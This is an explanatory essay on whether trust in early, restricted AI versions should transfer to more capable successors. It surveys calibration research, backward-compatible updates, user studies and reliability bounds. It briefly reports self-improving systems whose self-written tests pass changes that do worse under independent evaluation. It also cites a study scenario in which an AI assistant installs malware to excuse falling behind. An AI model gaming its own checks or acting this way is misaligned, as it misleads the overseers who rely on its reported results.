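# Does trust in limited early AI systems carry over to more capable successors?

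## What does it mean for trust to carry over between versions?

Companies often release an AI system in a limited form and expand it later. A driver-assistance system may at first work only on motorways, and a chatbot may at first draft emails but not be able to send them. If the limited version does well, the company replaces it with a successor that can do more or has fewer restrictions. By then users, regulators and the public have formed opinions about the system, and it is not obvious whether those opinions should apply to the successor.

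Suppose a driver has used a motorway-only driving assistant for a year. It holds the lane and keeps its distance, and the driver has never had to grab the wheel. Then an overnight update lets the assistant work in the city too, among junctions, cyclists and parked vans, and the driver turns it on with the same button on the way to work the next morning. The year of motorway driving is a real record, meaning a history of successes and failures observed in actual use, but a different version of the software produced it while doing a different job. Whether the driver is being sensible depends on what they trusted during that year and what they trusted it to do.

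### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in AI comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting a car steer itself. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can therefore differ. A driver who trusts the assistant might leave it off for a short trip, while one who half distrusts it might still switch it on after a long shift. A company that counts hours of use after an update is measuring reliance and should be cautious about reporting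 it as trust.

A system's trustworthiness is its ability to do what a person counts on it to do. The person's trust is calibrated when it matches that ability. Overtrust exceeds the system's ability and leads to misuse. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's ability and leads to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped them.

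The same review defines two other terms that matter for updates, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in ability barely changes the trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with highly specific trust would stay confident in the motorway mode but hold back on the city mode until they knew more. Operators showed this kind of specificity in laboratory experiments that Lee and See describe, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. However, those operators could see that the controllers were separate, while the driver sees only one button for both modes.

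### When trust is warranted

A match between trust and ability can still be luck. Suppose the city software happens to be excellent, but the driver trusts it completely because the new touchscreen looks expensive. The driver would have trusted it just as much if it had been poor. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar example to separate warranted from unwarranted trust. They hold that people always trust an AI system with respect to some "contract", a stated or implied commitment about how it will behave in a given context. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep the commitment, and a person's trust is warranted only if this ability causes it.

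Their definition can be tested by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. A company that ships an update to all its users runs something close to this experiment, whether or not anyone measures their trust. Unchanged trust right after the update proves little, because users haven't yet seen how the new version performs, and trust takes time to adjust even once they have. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most strongly at once, then leaves a residual effect that fades exponentially, and that a model with this kind of lag accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. The second measurement therefore has to wait until users have had a fair chance to notice the change, and an overtrusted successor can do damage in the meantime.

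When trust rests on past behaviour, Jacovi and colleagues add the condition that the cases in the evaluation must resemble those in which the person will later depend on the system. A year of motorway driving meets this condition fairly well for next week's motorway trip on the same software, but not for a trip through the city. "It has never gone wrong" is a different claim once the roads have changed, though how much weight a partly relevant record deserves is a separate statistical problem.

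The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A driver who has read thorough, independent tests of the city software is justified in trusting it even if it later fails. Nobody can directly observe trustworthiness when an update arrives, so only the justified sense can guide a decision. In that sense, trust in a successor is warranted when it rests on evidence that bears on the successor.

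### Who trusts, and what they trust

Trust usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X." An update obviously changes X, and less obviously, both A and B are ambiguous.

The user has some first-hand evidence, if only from their own roads, but most of the public has none. Pedestrians who meet the car in the city never chose to depend on it, and their opinion of it comes from news and talk. People respond more slowly to alarms that often prove false, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A regulator may bear none of the risk of the system it examines, and Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert in that position judges the system's trustworthiness without, strictly speaking, trusting it. Users who cannot check for themselves rely on that judgement, so one mistake by a regulator can mislead many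 people who never looked at the evidence.

B, the thing the driver trusts, may be this particular version, the product line, the company, or the testing that software goes through before it reaches the road. An update affects each of these differently.

A model's test scores can be a poor basis for trusting its successor, even when both have the same name. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored three generations of each of four families of small open-source chat models on fixed sets of 200 questions from five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected from chance alone by their reference calculation. Nearly half of the moves were downward. In the Qwen family, accuracy on the truthfulness questions rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.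 The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and some families changed size between generations, so the 8-point average is weak evidence about large commercial systems.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that an updated system is still the same system if it performs the same technical function, is subject to the same commitments and keeps the same level of trustworthiness. On this view, a company could replace the whole model and still have the same system. The city update, however, seems to create a new system, because it adds commitments about pedestrians and junctions that the motorway assistant never had. Ferrario also imagines a company that adapts its chatbot for a second country, adding content filters and a new user-safety commitment. The chief executive calls the result "just another version", while the engineers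 insist that there are now two systems. The theory tends to support the engineers.

This criterion helps identify when a system has kept its name but is no longer the same system. The driver cannot use it to decide whether to carry trust over, because applying it requires already knowing how trustworthy the successor is. It can also be coarse. In Ferrario's toy example, every accuracy of 90% or more earns the same top level, so a system that slipped from 97% to 91% would still count as the same system while making three times as many errors.

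Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and expect both to be competent and aligned with their interests. An update can improve competence but weaken alignment. For example, a travel assistant might become better at finding flights but begin to favour airlines that have paid for preferential treatment.

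Some philosophers would say that the company is the only proper object of trust here. On Katherine Hawley's account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises, trust differs from mere reliance because it involves commitment. A person who breaks a commitment betrays someone, whereas a shelf that gives way only disappoints its owner. Software makes no commitments, but a company that makes a familiar button do more has arguably made substantial ones.

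Trust in the testing process may survive the update. Suppose the company published test results before every release, and year after year the motorway assistant performed about as well as the tests had predicted. That history is evidence that the tests predict well, and it remains evidence after the update. If the company has now put the city software through equally demanding tests on city streets, the driver has some reason to trust it on the first morning, even though it has no record in the city.

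This only works if the company applied the process to the successor and the process suits the new job. A procedure that predicted lane-keeping well may predict behaviour at junctions badly. It also matters who runs the process. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help to produce their own successors, reports that when such systems write their own tests, changes that score well on those tests can do worse under independent evaluation. A company that evaluates its own system is in a different position, but the worry is similar. The survey's general rule is that a property verified in one version needs to be reassessed in later ones, and that a claim of trustworthiness should name the versions, tasks and untested conditions it covers.

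### Four kinds of restriction

The gaps in an earlier version's record depend on how the developer limited that version. Developers commonly limit systems in four ways, and a capability step (a change that lets a system do something it previously could not do or was not allowed to do) may loosen several of these limits at once.

A developer can restrict the conditions in which a system works, such as its roads, speeds or subjects. Lifting that limit exposes the system to situations missing from its track record. Tesla did this when it extended its driver assistance from motorways to city streets. A developer can also restrict the actions a system may take. Lifting that limit changes the consequences of a mistake, because an assistant that could only suggest a payment can now make one. Restricting the users, for instance to volunteers or trained staff, keeps out many careless and malicious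 people, and opening the system to everyone brings in requests that the early users never made. Finally, the developer can require a person to supervise the system and correct its errors before they cause harm. Ending that requirement removes those corrections, which may have made the track record look better than the software was.

Supervision complicates the idea of trust "carrying over". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less they trust them. A driver who has used a driving assistant for a year with both hands near the wheel has relied on it, but has trusted it only to a limited extent. If the successor needs no supervision, the company is asking for more trust than the driver ever gave, so even a perfect record under supervision cannot show that this much trust was safe.

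### Does trust carry over, and should it?

Whether people's trust does carry over between versions is a descriptive question that experiments and surveys can answer. Trust transfer theory, which *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applies to AI, addresses this question by explaining how trust in a familiar thing moves to an untested one, partly through judgements of competence and partly through feeling. Whether trust should carry over is a normative question, and the answer depends on how far evidence about the old system applies to the new one. Nearly everyone may get this wrong, and people who get it right may still have bad reasons.

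In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants partly carried their beliefs about its accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

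The researchers treat a full reset of trust between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. The experimenters set the accuracy on each task separately, but someone who doesn't know this may reasonably suspect that a system good at one task is somewhat better than average at another, since the same developer built both abilities. Some trust should then carry over, and the question is how much. Similarly, the driver has reason to place some trust in the city mode, because a year of motorway driving reveals something about the company's engineering. Full trust would be a mistake, because that year didn't show how the system handles junctions.

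Trusting a better successor too little is also a mistake. Manzini and colleagues warn that distrust can deprive people of useful help with education, work or access to services, and that this loss may fall mostly on groups that earlier technologies have already harmed. They also note that users of an older version may underestimate what an updated assistant can do. This can make them too wary to use it, or not wary enough if they don't realize that it can now spend their money.

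According to Lee and See, early unreliability has a lasting effect on trust even after the automation improves, perhaps because people who have gone back to manual control no longer see how it performs. A driver who gave up on a jerky first version of a driver-assistance system may never try its successor, however good it is.

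## Do people keep trusting an AI system after it changes?

People can adjust their trust after an update only if they hear about it or notice its effects. Companies release many updates without announcing them, or say too little about them for users to change how they use the system. In those cases, whether trust carries over depends on how well people can recognise a new version from its behaviour alone.

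### Noticing a new model

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested this with two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. They copied the search page of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old portraits. A user submits a photo, the model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides which, if any, show the same person. The newer model found more of the correct matches and returned far fewer wrong ones.

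The researchers recruited 252 people online and gave each of them eight searches. For every search, a program picked one of the two models at random, and participants weren't told which. From the second search onwards, they had to say whether the model was the same as in the previous search. To help them, the screen showed how long each search had taken, how many faces it had returned and how accurate they had rated it.

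Participants did no better than chance at telling whether the model had changed, getting 48.87% of 1,764 judgements right. Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at spotting a change (57% correct) than at spotting that nothing had changed (38%). This seems too generous, because participants tended to report a change whether or not there had been one. They said "different" 57% of the time after a real switch and 62% of the time when the model had stayed the same.

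The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one 20, so the length of the list should have revealed the switch. Yet neither the length of the list nor the speed of the search significantly predicted what participants said. They relied on how accurate the model had seemed, which was a poor guide because nearly every search used a different photo, and a difficult photo can make a good model look bad. Ordinary users have the same problem when a chatbot gives worse answers one week, because the company may have changed the model or the questions may have been harder.

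Participants did respond to the better model, even though they couldn't tell when they had it.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that the model retrieved, in the researchers' benchmark | 54% | 76% |
| Average accuracy rating from participants (−100 to 100) | 18 | 34 |
| Correct matches on the list that participants found | 56% | 63% |
| Participants' claimed matches that were right | 81% | 81% |
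| False matches when the list held no correct one | 25% | 28% |

With the new model, users spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled past about 12 fewer faces. Their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher. Believing that the model had changed had almost no effect on their behaviour, except that they scrolled through two more results. They were responding to the results they saw much more than to their beliefs about which version they had.

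Mohanty and colleagues conclude that a better model only slightly improved what people and model achieved together. Their measure probably understates the gain because it counts only matches the model had already put on the list, and the new model's main advantage was listing more matches. The last row of the table shows a more worrying result. When there was no match to find, participants picked a wrong face about as often with the better model as with the worse one.

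For a second study, the researchers followed ten regular users of the real website for two weeks. The site had added the new model in April 2023 and kept the old one, with a button for switching between them. These users knew there was a new model, but nobody told them how it differed. Each investigated ten photos and kept a diary. They chose the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both for the remaining 19. Some users found the old model's long lists exhausting, while others enjoyed searching through them.

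The users knew the model had been updated, but they did not have an accurate picture of what had changed. Two thought the old model was slower, though both models took the same time. One concluded that the new model was also reading words on the photographs. Others disagreed about which model gave more weight to hair, hats or face shape. Users can therefore learn from a "new model" notice that their old experience may be out of date, but not which parts of it.

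Neither study measured trust itself, and eight searches give people little time to get to know a model. Users with months of experience might be better at noticing a change, and some do notice when an update affects something they care about, as the backlash over changes to the companion chatbot Replika showed. But the experiment asked people to look for a change after every search, which few ordinary users do. If people who are looking for a switch can't detect it, most users of a silently updated system will keep treating it as the system they already know.

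### When a better system makes its users worse off

Trusting a successor in the same situations as the old system can be harmful even when the successor is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will need to be readmitted to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

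As a hypothetical example, suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and she catches every one because she double-checks its advice for that group. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all of them are on elderly patients, for whom she has stopped checking its advice. Although the new version makes fewer mistakes, 20 now affect patients' care, compared with none before.

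Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if it never breaks this kind of learned reliance. The new version must be right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old version was right. Formally, let m(x) be true when the user trusts the system on case x, and let A(x, h(x)) be true when version h recommends the right action for x. An update from h₁ to h₂ is compatible if, for every x, m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

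A developer with many users can't track what each of them has learned. The paper therefore adds a stricter definition of compatibility that doesn't depend on the user. The new version must be right in every case where the old one was. Few updates will meet this standard, so a compatibility score measures how close an update comes, as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

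The doctor's update would score 930 out of 950, or about 98%, even though all 20 of the new mistakes concern patients whom she no longer double-checks. The score gives every case equal weight, but the harm depends on which cases users have stopped checking. To protect the doctor, a developer would need to know about her habits as well as the model's errors.

The researchers tested whether incompatible updates hurt people in practice by hiring online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, a box appeared and Marvin classified it as defective or not. Players who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead work out the correct answer for certain, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16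 = 0). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on boxes that were blue and square, and accept its answers everywhere else.

After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, it kept making errors on the same kinds of boxes as before. For a second group, it made errors on only some of those boxes, such as small blue squares, so players could still safely rely on it in the same cases as before. For a third group, it made errors on some boxes it had previously judged correctly.

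The compatible update raised players' earnings. The incompatible update lowered their earnings below those of players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their performance later levelled off. Finding out after every round whether Marvin had been right helped them relearn. The doctor might wait a month to find out whether a patient came back, so she would relearn much more slowly, and her mistakes in the meantime would harm patients.

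Ordinary training does little to prevent updates that get wrong what the older model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second model always predicted better overall, but its compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct answers that it also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. This is a harsh test, since a model trained on 200 examples gets some answers right by luck, and most commercial updates start from a better model.

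Developers can train for compatibility directly. Training normally minimises a loss L, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The researchers propose minimising L + λD instead, where D is the new model's loss on the cases that the old model got right, and zero on all others. The number λ sets the extra penalty for new mistakes. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with only a small drop in accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy much more. A company may reasonably accept some new errors in exchange for a much better system, but it then needs to tell users where those errors are, because otherwise they will discover them by trusting the system where it is wrong.

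### Judging whether an update helped

The successor in Bansal's game was more accurate on average, but new versions are sometimes worse, and users need to be able to reject them. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and a simple computer-controlled agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves over five rounds. After each round, the program offered a replacement from a set of previously trained agents, choosing the one that best matched the corrections.

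The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group was only notified of each update, which the program adopted automatically. In 65% of that group's updates, the new agent outperformed the old one across a set of 18 test grids. The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. Some saw them on the grid where they had just given their corrections, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

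When the new agent was worse overall, participants' decisions depended heavily on which grid they saw. Those who saw the grid with the greatest difference rejected the harmful update 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar grid rejected it only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. They usually judged the agent's behaviour on that grid correctly, recognising an improvement there almost 90% of the time, but they could learn little from it about how the agent would behave elsewhere.

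A driver who tries an updated assistant only on the usual route to work runs the same kind of limited test. The experiment also suggests that users won't complain about such a test, because participants who saw the familiar grid found it more helpful than the other groups did in understanding how their corrections had changed the agent.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for money. Those who had seen the most revealing grids chose the agent most often, although the difference from some of the other groups could be due to chance. This was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who didn't, so seeing the revealing grids seems to have made their trust more accurate as well as greater.

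Solomon and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2020) as showing that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it perform worse. They describe that result in one sentence without numbers, so it is weaker evidence than their own experiment. People in that experiment did accept worse versions, but under particular conditions, with a demonstration that hid the problem.

### Drivers after over-the-air updates

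The face-recognition study, Marvin and the grid experiment all replaced one version of a system with another, so they are direct evidence about successors. But each successor did the same kind of task as its predecessor, only better or worse, and none had a restriction removed.

Kim's 2024 dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examines a change closer to a gain in capability. Over-the-air (remote) updates to a car's advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) can change how it steers, accelerates or brakes. Kim studied what drivers understood about a new system, including its limits and their own responsibilities, and how confident they were in that understanding.

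In one of Kim's studies, drivers who had tried a new system that warns of collisions or intervenes to prevent them were more confident that they understood it, but they did not understand it better. Trying a system that helps control the car improved drivers' understanding but did not necessarily make them more confident.

This may be because drivers can learn more from using some of these systems than others. Steering assistance acts continuously, so its weaknesses have many chances to appear, but a collision-warning system does nothing for most of a drive. A driver can use one for weeks without seeing anything go wrong, and may come to feel familiar with it without ever encountering its limits. If so, time spent with a successor is a bad measure of how ready someone is to rely on it, especially for functions that matter only in rare emergencies.

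Another of Kim's studies looked at what drivers carried over from an earlier system to a new one. Features that stayed the same helped them understand the new system, while differences were associated with more difficulty. This fits well with the experiments on Marvin. Old knowledge is useful but can mislead where the successor differs. Kim's work measured understanding and confidence, though, which don't show how much a driver would leave to the car.

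### Does failure spread more readily than success?

People may also distrust a system because an earlier version failed. Most of the evidence on how distrust spreads comes from experiments with a single system or several separate ones, so it applies to successors only indirectly.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. For some participants, the stated confidence was a fair guide throughout. For others, the system gave wrong answers with high confidence on questions 11 to 15, then went back to normal.

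Those five answers lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5. In a follow-up that varied the number of bad answers, a single one had no significant effect, but three or more did. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five could tell good answers from bad almost as well as the control group, with 90% of their decisions correct against 92%. But they still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

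The distrust also spread between subjects. When only the mathematics answers went wrong, people also bet less on trivia, and vice versa. Their bets fell a little over half as much on the unaffected subject as on the affected one, so they did distinguish between the two. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment similarly carried over only part of their beliefs between tasks.

The simulated system's return to normal after question 15 is somewhat like a successor fixing a fault, although nobody replaced the system. Participants' remaining caution fits Lee and See's point that early unreliability has a lasting effect. The comparison with a successor is limited because participants had no reason to think that anyone had repaired the system, and the whole experiment took about seven minutes.

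The timing of a mistake can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a system that sorted 14 images and, except in the control groups, wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. Trust depended on when that mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on overall accuracy. The researchers point out that a company could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs so that the best ones come last. Two successors with the same error rate could therefore start with different amounts of trust, depending on when people happened to see their mistakes.

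People can also come to distrust systems unconnected to the one that failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. In the first, participants read a news story about the state of Arkansas wrongly cutting a disabled woman's hours of care. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was again about half a point in a nationally representative US sample of 300 people and in a sample of people with a background in technology.

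They call this pattern algorithmic transference and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this accounted for most of the gap. Their knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question quiz, made no difference. In another study, the gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the failed system belonged to a varied group.

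Participants in the first study might already have expected more mistakes from algorithms. The study can't rule this out, because everyone in it had read about a failure and no comparison group showed what people thought beforehand. In the later studies, which partly address this problem, the researchers told everyone how often benefit calculations are wrong in general, and the gap remained until the researchers described the systems as varied.

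If perceived similarity is the cause, people should readily hold a system's failures against its successor, which usually has the same maker and often the same name. Longoni and colleagues did not test this. If their explanation is right, a company with a troubled product would also have an incentive to present the next version as entirely new, whether or not it is. People would then discount a bad record that may still be relevant.

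*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar spread in moral judgements. Participants read about an office assistant that either downloaded software in the normal way or deliberately installed a malicious program as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad act worsened opinions of the assistant's whole group about equally whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. An AI's misconduct raised the expectation that AIs in general would act badly from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, while a human's misconduct left the same expectation about humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05.

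The "double standard" in the title is that one bad case changed people's view of AIs more than their view of humans, perhaps because they had met many humans and few AIs. Even after reading about Ezal's misconduct, people still expected less bad behaviour from AIs than from humans. The experiments measured moral opinion, and someone could think badly of AIs in general while continuing to rely on one for their spreadsheets.

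These findings don't show that an AI's failures affect how people judge other AI systems more than its successes do. Longoni and colleagues compared failures by machines with failures by people, and Manoli and colleagues compared a bad act with a neutral one. Testing for that difference would also require a group that saw an AI do unusually well and then answered the same questions about other systems.

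Success on one task does seem to raise trust in an AI on other tasks under some conditions. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study, which reports that people treat a task's difficulty for humans as a guide to its difficulty for AI. They read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A successor that solves an advanced mathematics problem could therefore gain more trust with everyday work than it deserves, while one that makes an elementary mistake could lose more than it should.

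Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a single success or failure didn't change their estimate. When it did, the changes followed patterns regular enough for a computer model to predict.

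These patterns can make a more capable model less reliable in use. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who sees the second solve a hard calculus problem may decide that it can do all mathematics. If that user then asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

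The researchers used the data to predict which questions people would give to real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When mistakes had serious consequences, brief use led people to overestimate the largest models, and more capable ones such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them. Newer models can do far more than GPT-4, so those errors may no longer occur. The underlying problem will remain as long as a model can succeed at something hard and fail at something that looks easier.

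Participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models, so this is not a test of updates either. It does suggest why moving to a more capable system can be risky even if the successor is better at everything. Its new abilities encourage people to hand over new kinds of work, some of which it may not be able to do.

### When users stop checking

Overtrust does the most damage when people stop looking for errors. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a decision to check less often and use game theory to study when that decision is worthwhile. Their results come from a mathematical model and include no data about real users.

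In the model, a user deals with a developer over ten rounds. The developer makes either a safe product, at an extra cost c, or an unsafe one, at the risk of a penalty v. The user benefits from a safe product and loses from an unsafe one. Each check costs the user an amount ε. A cautious user checks every time and stops using the product after finding it unsafe. A more trusting user starts the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row checks only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, the trusting user makes an average of 4.75 checks (3 + 7 × ¼) instead of 10, saving more than half the cost of checking.

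In the model, users and developers each tend to copy the more successful members of their own group. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe products was much smaller than the cost of making them safe. When checking took little effort, developers still settled on safe products, because enough users would have caught unsafe ones. When it took moderate effort, behavior cycled. Users stopped checking once most products were safe, developers switched to unsafe ones, and users started checking again. When checking took a lot of effort, unsafe products took over and users eventually stopped using them.

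If the penalty v exceeds c, however, safe development can last even when users always adopt the product and never check it. Bashir and colleagues still argue that users should check at least occasionally, and that policymakers should keep the cost of checking low. For an updated system, that could mean publishing what changed and which tests the new version passed, so that each user doesn't have to rediscover its faults.

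The model omits the case that matters most for successors, a product that changes after users have come to trust it. Its developers are either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so a user who has seen three safe rounds can check less often at no risk. But a real product can become unsafe in the fourth round, and a user who by then was checking only a quarter of the time would use the unsafe version four times, on average, before a check revealed it.

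## When is an old version's safety record evidence about the new one?

Users may be right to carry their trust over to a successor if the old version's record is good evidence about the new one. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, have studied this problem for decades. They usually describe a system by its failure probability per demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. They can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from the system's record. A perfect record supports only a fairly modest claim, even about the system that produced it.

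### What a clean record shows

If a system fails with probability p on each demand, and its failures are independent of one another, the chance that it handles n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. After n demands with no failures, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. For example, after 3,000 demands without a failure, the upper bound is about 1 failure in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

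A system exactly at the 95% bound would average three failures in its next n demands. A year without a failure therefore doesn't rule out several failures in the following year, even if the system and its use stay the same.

The same bound appears in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems. *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009) reprints one part of the standard. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail. At 95% confidence, a system that acts only on demand needs 300 past demands without a failure for the lowest level and 300,000 for the highest. These figures hold only if past demands resemble future ones in kind and frequency, failures are independent, and someone would have noticed any failure.

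AI products' failures often come in clusters. An assistant that misreads one junction will probably misread it every morning, so 1,000 trips on one route provide less evidence than 1,000 trips on different routes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed reliability estimates. Failures can also go unnoticed, as when a chatbot invents a plausible reference. If users notice only 1 failure in 10, then 30,000 uses without a reported failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

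*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

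That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. Less serious events are more common, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

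*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two car-industry companies based their estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a different method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection applies to the estimates in the billions but not to the 275 million figure, which comes from the same calculation as the 3/n bound and doesn't use the normal distribution.

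A fleet of 100 cars is also small. If a company had 100,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 100 days. But the software would have to stay the same for those 100 days. If every update counts as a new system, n goes back to zero each time, and this company would never reach 275 million miles if it updated its cars every month. So developers have a strong reason to want the old version's miles to count towards the new one.

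### Adding the belief that the new version is no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how far an old system's record can support claims about its replacement. They considered cases such as a nuclear plant replacing its emergency shutdown system with one built for the same job. The plant's engineers know a lot about the old system and little about the new one, but may have good reasons to think the new one fails no more often.

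Regulators already accept informal versions of a "no-worse" claim, that a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, and French railway law requires that changes leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues examine what an assessor can conclude from such a claim when they hold it with a stated confidence, c.

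In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p. With probability c, the new system's failure probability is at most p. With probability 1 − c the no-worse claim is false, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad the new system might then be. In the worst case, it fails every time. The new system's expected failure probability is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

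If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the bound is 0.0009 + 0.1 = 0.1009. So even with the old system's excellent record, the assessor can conclude only that the new one should fail no more than about once in 10 demands. Almost all of the bound comes from the 10% doubt. Lowering the bound to 1 in 500 would require about 99.9% confidence.

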